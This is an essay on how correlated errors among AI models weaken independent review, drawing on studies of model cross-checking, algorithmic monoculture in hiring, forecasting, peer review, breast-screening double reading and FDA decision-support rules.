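In a later experiment, Song tested how best to use two reviews instead of one. In the main comparison, two Claude reviews in new sessions together found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%, a gain of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 22). Adding a Gemini 2.5 Pro review to the mixed pair raised the total by only 1.3 points.

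Reviews by different models overlapped less than repeat reviews by the same model. When one model reviewed twice, both reviews typically found 52% to 62% of the errors that either found. When Claude did one review and another developer's model did the other, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Claude did best on code, and the other developers' models did better on tutorials. Changing models also had a drawback, because about 9% of the other models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their own knowledge, most often when they said a real feature or tool did not exist.

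GPT-5.4 was also the best single reviewer, which seriously weakens the claim that using different models helped. Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 documents where every session had worked. The mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The mixed pair may have done better than the first pair of Claude reviews just because it included a better reviewer.

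The data also have problems. The documents and the answer key were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. A program matched findings to errors partly by comparing words, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found. It could also count a finding as correct when it named the right line but the wrong fault, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Only summaries of Claude's reviews survive. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding tool that could read files in its working folder. Song has no record of which folder that was, though nothing in GPT-5.4's reviews suggests that it saw the answers.

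The headline figures also come from Claude's first run, when it found 56 errors. It found only 37 and 29 in the next two. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Claude pair, so the evidence that mixed pairs find more errors is stronger than the evidence for how many more they find.

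Planted errors may hide the main advantage of checking with a different model. Claude wrote these errors on purpose, so it could presumably have given the right answers. A model would make a real 30-day error even when asked for the correct answer, and a different model should help most with errors of that kind. Song looked for this effect in older data on models that checked their own genuine mistakes. When a check by Claude 3 Opus replaced one of two such checks, the share of wrong responses caught changed by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Those models date from early 2024 or before, and the two same-model checks used different prompts, so the result is only weak evidence against an advantage from using a different model.

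### Why less correlation can make so little difference

Gorbett and colleagues seem to contradict Song. In their tests, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but this reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. When they read the models' internal activity another way, false agreement was higher between families, at 8.9% versus 8.4%.

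The two-checker formula, which adds a correlation term to the product of the two miss rates, explains how both results can hold. Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models happened to be less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Leaving them out gives a fairer comparison:

| Pair of models | Product of miss rates | Correlation term | False agreement |
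|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

Switching to a different model family reduced only the correlation term, by about a point. The product barely changed because the models from other families were no more accurate.

In Song's experiment, the new reviewer, GPT-5.4, was better than Claude as well as different. It missed 57.3% of the errors, while Claude's first run missed 62.7%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same 35.9% of the errors. Both actually missed the same 43.3%. The difference, 7.4 points, is the correlation term, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

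The two Claude reviews both missed 57.3% of the errors. Claude's other runs missed 75.3% and 80.7%, so the product of that pair's miss rates was either 47.2% or 50.6%. Replacing the second Claude review with GPT-5.4's lowered that product by at least 11 points, out of a total gain of 14 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from GPT-5.4's lower miss rate, and lower correlation contributed at most three points.

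A firm choosing a model to check answers should therefore first ask how many of the drafting model's errors it misses. The developer's name is a poor guide. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, a much wider spread than the one-point difference between family and non-family pairs. However, they measured verdicts on fixed claims, not checks of text that one of the models had written. The drafting model's miss rate on its own errors may be close to 100%, and a different model could lower both terms.

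### When the second model is surprised

A model's probabilities can also indicate doubt about an answer, even when it isn't asked for an opinion. Gorbett and Jana ran a second model over the first model's answer, recorded the probability it assigned to each piece of text, and combined these probabilities into a score for how surprising the whole answer was. In one example, Llama-3-8B incorrectly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model assigned "1942" a low probability.

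On the multiple-choice test, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The gap was widest for errors that the first model made with confidence. When OLMo-7B answered, its own uncertainty predicted errors no better than chance (0.50), while surprise from a Qwen model of the same size scored 0.90.

The second model's surprise can warn of an error only if the second model doesn't share that error. On one set of trivia questions, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were almost equally accurate and seemed to have similar gaps in their knowledge. For that pair, surprise scored 0.42, slightly worse than a coin toss, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Across the pairs tested on those questions, surprise worked better when the second model was much more accurate than the first. On the multiple-choice test, the difference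 in accuracy didn't matter.

The method can also mark a correct answer as wrong because its wording is unusual, and ordinary chatbots don't show their users these probabilities. A software company could still build the method into a review tool that flags surprising passages, which would show the lawyer where to look without telling her the answer.

### What it means when two models agree

If two models disagree, the solicitor knows to look for an error, but both can give the same wrong answer. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the models disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. They both made the remaining errors, so comparing their answers didn't reveal them.

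They also calculated what share of the claims accepted by both models were false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the typical share was between 8% and 37% on three sets of claims and below 3% on a fourth, which consisted of simple statements such as comparisons of numbers. They could prove that some of these agreements were false without an answer key, because both models had also accepted the opposite claim.

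Half the claims in these tests were false, whereas the law firm's AI makes an error in 10% of letters, so the 37% figure can't be applied directly to letters that two AIs approve. A better measure to apply is how much more often two models both accept a true claim than a false one. They did so about twice as often on the worst of the three test sets and about twelve times as often on the best. If the firm's models matched the worst result, a letter they both approved would have about a 5% chance of containing an error, down from 10%, and if they matched the best, the chance would be about 1%.

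Those estimates assume that neither model wrote the letter. If one of them did, it was likely to approve the letter anyway, so the solicitor has little more to go on than the other model's opinion.

### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether ratings from several models help people notice bad advice. The trial gave 72 doctors with training in AI six written cases to assess, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating beside each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic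 reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The same doctors saw a second cue, a notice of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. No group saw only the light or only the notice, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The notice might have made the doctors more careful with every recommendation, even if they learned nothing from the colours.

The trial also can't show that using three model families was better than using one, because no group saw a light based on a single model. According to the trial's registration, the planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was the model that had given the advice. The light was to turn red when average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only when all three models were 100% confident.

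Planted errors were probably easier for the rating models to detect. GPT-5.1 was rating advice that people had altered, which it had no particular tendency to accept. If the advice had contained GPT-5.1's own mistake, it might have rated the advice highly, and the other two models might have shared the error. A green light would then have made the doctors more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Testing this would require a trial using the model's genuine errors, with separate groups for the notice, a light based on one model, and a light based on models from three families.

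## Separate reviewers who consult the same few models

The tenant could have taken the letter to a second law firm, and the landlord's lawyer had good reason to check the deadline too. Similarly, patients ask a second hospital for an opinion, companies hire outside auditors, and journals send papers to a second peer reviewer. These checkers work for different employers, sometimes on opposing sides, and don't coordinate which AI they consult. But if a few models dominate the market, the checkers will often pick the same one.

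Suppose three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and two reviewers each pick one at random in those proportions. The chance that they pick the same model is the sum of the squared shares:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is. If a share u of reviewers consult an AI, the chance that two reviewers consult the same model is u² × 0.38, so doubling u quadruples that chance.

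The sum also assumes that reviewers choose their models independently, but colleagues often use the same software because their employer bought it. Suppose the market consists of two equally large groups, in which the models' shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, and 20%, 50% and 30%. The overall shares are the same as before, but two reviewers from the same group now use the same model 52% of the time on average, and two from different groups do so 24% of the time. A hospital might therefore get a more independent second opinion from another hospital that buys its software elsewhere.

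Reviewers who pick different models can still get the same errors. Begin and colleagues' average error correlations are 0.68 for the same model and 0.40 for different models. If two reviewers have a 38% chance of picking the same model, the average correlation between their models' errors is about 0.51. It would be 0.26 if different models' errors were independent. Making every reviewer use a different model would lower it only to 0.40. In the law firm example, with models that miss 15% of errors, two reviewers who chose models at random would send out 0.47% of letters with errors. Two who always used different models would send out 0.43%, still slightly more than the 0.40% without AI.

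### Which tools doctors use, and which models they run on

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 American doctors used AI at work, double the share in 2023. Much of that use was for paperwork, which has little to do with second opinions, but nearly 40% of the doctors used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents both used it this way rose from about 2% to almost 16%.

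EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports which AI products doctors use, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,165 doctors in seven countries. It found that 83% used ChatGPT, 50% used Gemini, 36% used the medical question-answering service OpenEvidence, and 32% used the AI search in UpToDate, a medical reference work. These figures aren't market shares, since many doctors use several tools and the total is 201%. If doctors divided their questions among the four products in proportion to these figures, two doctors with the same question would choose the same product about 29% of the time.

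OpenEvidence is more dominant in the United States. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 paper on its use by 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors in a Stanford and Harvard study had chosen it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. If one product handles more than half of all consultations, two doctors will both choose it more than a quarter of the time.

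Doctors are poorly placed to check the answers to many of these questions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the October paper, reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's field. It also points out that three of the paper's authors work for the company and that the paper didn't measure whether the answers were right.

Counting products can understate the overlap, because different products may run on the same model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, evaluated Doctorina, a clinical AI product whose source code listed OpenAI's o3 as the model for its "doctor" and GPT-5 for its final recommendations. A doctor who used Doctorina to check an answer from ChatGPT would have been checking one OpenAI model's output with another.

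Most users can't read the source code to find out whose models a product uses. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, describes its clinical AI as using "multiple large language models" and more than 30 of its own agents, but that description doesn't identify who made the models. If UpToDate's answers came from an OpenAI model, the 29% chance of a match in the survey example would rise to 42%. OpenEvidence calls its models "proprietary" and "medically-specialized", but a company can make a proprietary model by adapting someone else's. In September 2026, TechTarget reported that OpenEvidence had released four new models, named Darwin, Osler, Sackett and Snow. Osler was an upgrade to the model behind the main service, so a new error in it could reach hundreds of thousands of clinicians at once.

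The same suppliers also serve other professions. HLTH's *Wolters Kluwer and OpenAI Expand Enterprise AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that Wolters Kluwer gained broader access to OpenAI's models for its products in health, law, tax, accounting and compliance. Its platform can also use other companies' models, so the report doesn't show which model answers a particular question. But a company's lawyer and its outside auditor could be using the same model through products with different names. So could engineers, since one version of Amazon's coding assistant ran on Claude.

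Some doctors consult more than one AI system. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* quotes the physician Adam Rodman, who looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion. This gives him some independence if the two systems are built on different models. But Spichak also reports that many hospitals are introducing assistants built on general-purpose models, which could make such differences rarer.

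### A better tool can make the group worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that everyone can end up worse off when each professional makes the seemingly reasonable choice to use the most accurate tool available. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

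If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's runner-up, because the first has already hired the top candidate. The second firm's own evaluator would have given it a separate opinion of the remaining candidates. The proof assumes that a separate opinion helps, in the sense that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either is better on average than the runner-up in the same ranking.

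A firm whose rival uses the algorithm will therefore keep its human evaluator if the algorithm is only slightly more accurate. At some higher level of accuracy, the firm does equally well with either. At that level, its rival's use of the algorithm already harms it, because a rival that picks more accurately leaves weaker candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, so both adopt it and make worse hires on average than if neither had.

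The losses in Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing the algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later put a limit on the loss. If no hire has negative value and every ranking is more likely to order two candidates correctly than wrongly, the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself.

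That limit still allows a large increase in the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers independently miss 5% of errors each, then both start relying completely on a model that misses 4%. Each reviewer now misses fewer errors, but both miss the same ones. The share of errors that at least one of them catches falls from 99.75% to 96%, well within a factor of two, while the share that both miss rises sixteenfold, from 0.25% to 4%.

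### Who gains when employers share a model

Critics of monoculture in hiring worry most about the applicant whom every employer rejects. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 60 real CVs, 30 real job descriptions and 20 language models that rated how well each CV fitted each job. In one test, 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, which is about what five or six firms ranking at random would produce. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview. Some of this overlap is appropriate, since some applicants were unsuited to the job.

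Peng and Garg had already argued in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) that counting rejections this way is misleading. Firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so the same number of people end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. In their model, applicants are better off on average when firms share an algorithm. A person with a high score gets offers from every firm and can accept the best, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. Employers do worse, because a strong candidate who happens to score low gets no second chance from a firm that judges differently. Some of those candidates are also less likely to find any job.

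Kim and colleagues found the same benefit for applicants in a second simulation, where 60 people competed for 30 jobs. Those who were hired got employers they liked more when every firm used the same model. Of the arrangements that used language models, this one was the worst for firms. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. Greater accuracy seems to have outweighed the loss of diversity. But the single shared model was also picked at random, so it was often weaker than the recent ones. Letting every firm share the best model would have been a fairer test of diversity.

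The applicants' gain doesn't apply to most professional checks. It comes from choosing among several offers for a limited number of jobs, and a tenant with a wrong letter has no such choice. If two law firms both miss the 30-day error, no other tenant gets a better letter as a result.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture, and in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that it is less of a problem than critics suppose. They point out that the theoretical models favouring diversity assume independent errors, but human recruiters share biases too. They also expect competition to help, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates that other firms' algorithms overlook. A landlord's lawyer has a similar incentive to find the tenant's mistake, but an unpaid peer reviewer gains little by noticing what a colleague missed.

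They also argue that a shared algorithm needn't rely on a single estimate. In their simulations, firms hired the best people when they all used one algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimate. Separate algorithms did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse still. A widely used medical AI could also combine several models. However, the simulated estimates had independent errors. Kohli's nine real models did not, and their majority vote was barely better than the best single model.

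Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared algorithm may never get feedback on the candidates it wrongly ranks low, because nobody hires them. AI review could have a similar problem. If every lawyer signs the letters a model approves and nobody checks the statute, the model's developer may not hear about the 30-day error until a tenant loses an appeal.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

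Spiro's study of Metaculus found no detectable influence of AI on the crowd's forecasts. It also had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, though Kish's formula gives 1.2. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, a bias that averaging their forecasts can't correct.

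The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' judgement overlaps. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event had a 60% chance and three forecasters all said so, they would all be 40 percentage points too low if it happened and 60 too high if it didn't. Their errors would be correlated because the event was uncertain, even though none of them had misjudged its probability.

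Spiro estimated that after ChatGPT's release, the crowd's forecasts moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, beyond any movement towards the truth (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%). This is evidence against a large influence on these forecasters, but reliably detecting an effect as small as the estimate would take about 500 questions, and the study had 179.

The test is weaker still because the "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023 onward, only two months after ChatGPT's release and before the three models in the study existed. Metaculus also reports a median, which may barely move if a minority of forecasters copy an AI. The result is therefore weak evidence about doctors in 2026, many of whom consult AI about subjects outside their specialty.

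The study also raises the possibility that models learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd overestimated the chance of technology events by an average of 25 percentage points, the same as the models did. Across five topics, the crowd's average errors correlated with the models' at 0.87, though that is too few topics to be confident about this. If the resemblance is real, an AI may confirm mistakes a reviewer was already inclined to make.

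### Three reviewers for one paper

Scientific peer review combines many of these problems. Suppose a conference sends a paper to three reviewers, and each consults one of the three models with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. There is a 16% chance that all three pick the same model and an 82% chance that at least two do. If they let the AI write their whole reviews, they defer to it completely, and an editor can't tell whether three favourable reports reflect three judgements or one.

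The author may also have used the same model. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows both authors and reviewers to use AI under its 2027 rules. Authors can use AI to fix mistakes before submitting, which can improve papers but also changes which mistakes are left for reviewers to find.

Suppose a model misses 20% of the errors in a set of papers, and their authors correct everything it finds. The remaining errors are all ones the model missed. If two runs of the model have an error correlation of 0.68, a reviewer who runs it again can expect it to miss 74% of the remaining errors. A different model that also misses 20% of errors overall, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.40 with the first model's, would miss 52%. By using the different model, the reviewer would catch nearly twice as many of the remaining errors (48% instead of 26%), but still far fewer than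 the 80% that model catches overall.

Conferences that accept a fixed number of papers also resemble the job market that Peng and Garg describe. Shared AI reviewers wouldn't reduce the number of accepted papers, but they could make the selection worse. A good paper that the model undervalues might also be undervalued at the next conference, where new reviewers would normally give it another chance.

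If three reviewers approve a paper that cites a nonexistent article, they may all have trusted the same AI, or they may not have looked up the references, in which case they would have missed the error even without AI. To tell which happened, an editor would need to know whether and how each reviewer checked the reference. Asking a model without library access whether the reference looks right is a poor check, because references invented by AI tend to be plausible. Searching a library catalogue for the title works whichever models the author and the other reviewers used.

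## Medicine: double reading and second opinions

Breast screening had formal second opinions long before it had AI, so it offers unusually good evidence on how checkers influence one another. In Britain and much of Europe, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. The first decides whether to recall her for more tests or clear her until the next round, and the second then examines the same images. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, which is called *blinding*. Others show it, including four of the five British services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). If the readers disagree, a third reader or a panel arbitrates. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to avoid unnecessary recalls.

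If both readers clear a woman who has cancer, the case never reaches arbitration. Double reading therefore works best when the two readers miss different cancers and the second is willing to contradict the first.

### Second readers before AI

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded and unblinded second readers using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. At women's first screenings, unblinded second readers recalled 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled, and blinded second readers recalled 69.8%. Both groups recalled about 2.3% of these women when the first reader had cleared them.

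If the two groups were otherwise alike, unblinded readers went along with about 16% of the recalls they would have opposed, but showed no sign of deferring to clearances. This was the safer pattern in the law firm example. But two readers who agree on a recall often bypass arbitration, so more healthy women have further tests. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when the reader was not. Cancer detection didn't clearly differ between the groups.

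Blinding may not explain all of this. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they read first and had no other decision to see in either case. The safer pattern may not hold everywhere. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch programme without arbitration in which blinded pairs found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded pairs.

Experience and reading order also affect how often readers agree. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where second readers start without seeing the first opinion but can choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less with colleagues who had less. For four of the ten readers the researchers could test,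 agreement with the same partners differed significantly depending on who read first, which shouldn't happen if readers judge separately.

The records don't show who looked at the first opinion. Pairs that agreed more didn't find significantly fewer cancers, but the test was weak because the 712 cancers were spread over 81 pairs.

### Three places for an AI

An AI can replace one of the two readers, or it can advise both. If it replaces one, the remaining reader may or may not see its opinion.

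| Position of the AI | Who sees its opinion | Dependence it creates |
|---|---|---|
| One of two separate readers | The arbitrator, if there is a disagreement | The AI and the human reader may miss the same difficult cancers, and the arbitrator may trust the AI too much or too little |
| First reader, with visible marks | The second reader | The second reader may adopt the AI's errors or dismiss its correct marks |
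| Aid to both readers | Both readers | One wrong or missing mark can mislead both readers |

Giving both readers the same AI aid creates the same problem as the solicitor and the partner consulting one model, but it can still improve the results if the AI is good enough. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial called MASAI, in which software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two people read the examinations that scored 10, and one person read the rest. Readers looked at the images first without the software's marks and then with them. This procedure found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under ordinary double reading. It did not raise the recall rate, and it nearly halved the reading work.

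The trial compared whole procedures, so it can't show how often the software led two readers into the same error. The number of human readers also depended on the software's score, so a cancer that the software scored too low had only one human reader instead of two.

### The AI as a separate reader

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated using an AI as the second reader of 275,900 past examinations from seven sites in Britain and Hungary. At least one author was affiliated with Kheiron, the company that made the AI. They kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. When the first reader and the AI disagreed, they used the original arbitrator's decision, or the original second reader's if there had been no arbitration.

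The simulated pairs were no worse than human pairs on any main measure, within a 10% margin, and the AI would have cut human workload by 30% to 45%. But the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Many of the extra disagreements came from false alarms. At the British sites, the AI recalled about 10% of healthy women, compared with 3% to 5% for the first readers.

Some of the disagreements were about cancers that people had missed. The AI flagged 111 of 373 *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, while the first readers had flagged 26. Yet the simulated double reading recalled only 27 of the 111 that the AI flagged.

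The method made much of this loss inevitable. If both original readers had cleared a woman, there was usually no arbitration decision to use, so the simulation used the second reader's clearance and overruled the AI. The second reader had also been able to see the first reader's opinion, so this substitute for an arbitrator may not have been independent. A real arbitrator who saw the AI's opinion might have recognised more of these cancers.

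Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Their 22 readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 past cases. Google made the AI and employed some of the authors. The table shows the share of later cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the share that the arbitrators recalled.

| Cancers and readers | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
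|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, two people | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Interval cancers, one person and the AI | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, two people | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, one person and the AI | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI flagged cancers that people had missed, but the arbitrators rejected most of these findings. Using the AI as the second reader was no worse than using two people, within a 5% margin, but it did not significantly increase the number of cancers found. Kelly and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 18% before arbitration for the same Google system.

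An independent check adds little if the people who receive its objections can't tell which ones are right. This was difficult for the arbitrators because 8,148 of the 8,732 cases were not cancer. They overruled the AI on 93 women whose cancer was found then or later. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. In 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had some reason to reject it. In 44 it had marked the right place, though often along with other, mistaken marks.

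In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's marks visible. They were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer. The AI couldn't influence the original readers because its results were used only after they had finished.

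### When the second reader sees the AI's marks

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested an AI in Strasbourg as a first reader whose marks the second reader could see. Four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A random half of the cases came with marks from a commercial AI, and the rest with marks from one of five other radiologists. For a separately chosen half of the cases, the researchers told the second reader whether the marks came from a person or the AI. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the AI's maker.

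The second readers were more critical of the AI's opinions than of their colleagues'. When the researchers compared first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI, mainly because the second readers removed its false alarms. But the AI had produced more false alarms, and final accuracy was still lower when it read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% when a colleague did.

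Telling second readers who had made the marks raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. The paper's abstract attributes this to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the figures combine AI and human first readers. These percentages match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each, so they appear to be shares of all readings rather than of errors. Counting each breast separately, the second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors, or 48%.

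Their suspicion also did harm. Thirteen times, a second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but none dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked. The final decisions caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. If both arrangements had the same number of cancers, that gap is about ten more missed cancers with the AI first, so the 13 dismissals are enough to explain it.

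These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. One possible reason is that the Strasbourg readers had studied a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. They were also better at correcting errors that were easier to recognise. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. The Strasbourg study included an unusually high proportion of cancers and left out earlier mammograms, so the rates would differ in ordinary screening.

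### Errors that arbitration can't reach

A reader who can't see the AI's opinion isn't influenced by it, but may still make the same mistakes as the AI. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Two of the four authors worked for VUNO, which made the AI. The AI and three specialists labelled the photographs separately. The researchers then simulated double reading by pairing one specialist's label with the AI's and using another specialist's label to settle any disagreement. An AI error was therefore corrected only if both specialists were right.

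For age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, the specialists corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms but only 3% to 30% of its misses, depending on which two took part. The specialists rarely raised false alarms, but some missed many cases. One flagged 7.8% of the photographs although 14.2% showed the disease, so that specialist must have missed at least 45% of cases. The specialists agreed more on diabetic retinopathy, and they corrected about half of the AI's misses for that disease.

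Nobody saw anyone else's label, so these shared misses can't have come from deference. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, some photographs were probably hard for everyone. Two specialists and the AI together found between 84.2% and 95.0% of macular degeneration cases, depending on which specialists were chosen, compared with 84.5% for three specialists. The comparison probably favours the all-human group, because the specialists' own labels helped determine the right answers.

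### A drafted letter and two chatbots

A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark can look at the image, but a doctor checking a letter drafted by a language model may see only the letter unless she opens the patient's record.

Suppose an AI drafts a hospital discharge letter. It leaves out a blood test showing severe kidney disease and advises the patient to continue metformin, a diabetes drug that is unsafe for people with that condition. The doctor pastes the letter into a medical chatbot and asks whether the plan is safe. The chatbot says it is, because the letter shows a common drug prescribed for its usual purpose. A colleague who has to check the medicines pastes the same letter into the chatbot and gets the same answer.

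Another company's chatbot might well approve too, because the letter doesn't contain the fact that makes the plan dangerous. Checking the laboratory results would expose the problem no matter which AI wrote the letter.

A different model has a better chance of catching the error if the letter includes the blood test but the first model has misunderstood what the result means for the drug. The two models may still share the misunderstanding, though. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* tested 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. The correlation between any two models' accuracy across questions ranged from 0.39 to 0.58. By Kish's formula, two such models are equivalent to between 1.27 and 1.44 independent ones.

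The models' performance correlated only weakly with that of human test takers (0.09 to 0.13). This suggests that a doctor who hasn't consulted an AI would be a more independent check than a second chatbot, though not necessarily a more accurate one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and exam questions supply the relevant facts, while a drafted letter may leave some out.

The discharge letter is hypothetical, but there is evidence for separate steps in the example. A chatbot drafted reports for specialists in the trial by Tao and colleagues, some doctors already ask chatbots for second opinions, and planted errors misled doctors in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. None of this evidence covers a model's own error passing from a draft through two clinicians who each consult a chatbot. Any estimate of how often such an error would survive, or of how often two clinicians ask the same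 model about the same patient, is therefore conjecture. The screening studies are only a partial guide because their readers often rejected an AI's objections, whereas the danger in the discharge letter is that both clinicians accept an AI's approval. If they do, there is no disagreement to trigger arbitration.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether some medical software counts as a regulated device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

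1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Mammography AI does not meet the first condition, so it remains a device. A tool that suggests treatments to doctors based on written records may qualify for the exemption.

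*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how software can meet the fourth condition. The software should identify its intended users, its intended patients and the information it needs. It should describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and point out missing or unexpected patient data. The guidance cites automation bias as a reason for caution.

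Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts cardiovascular events within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

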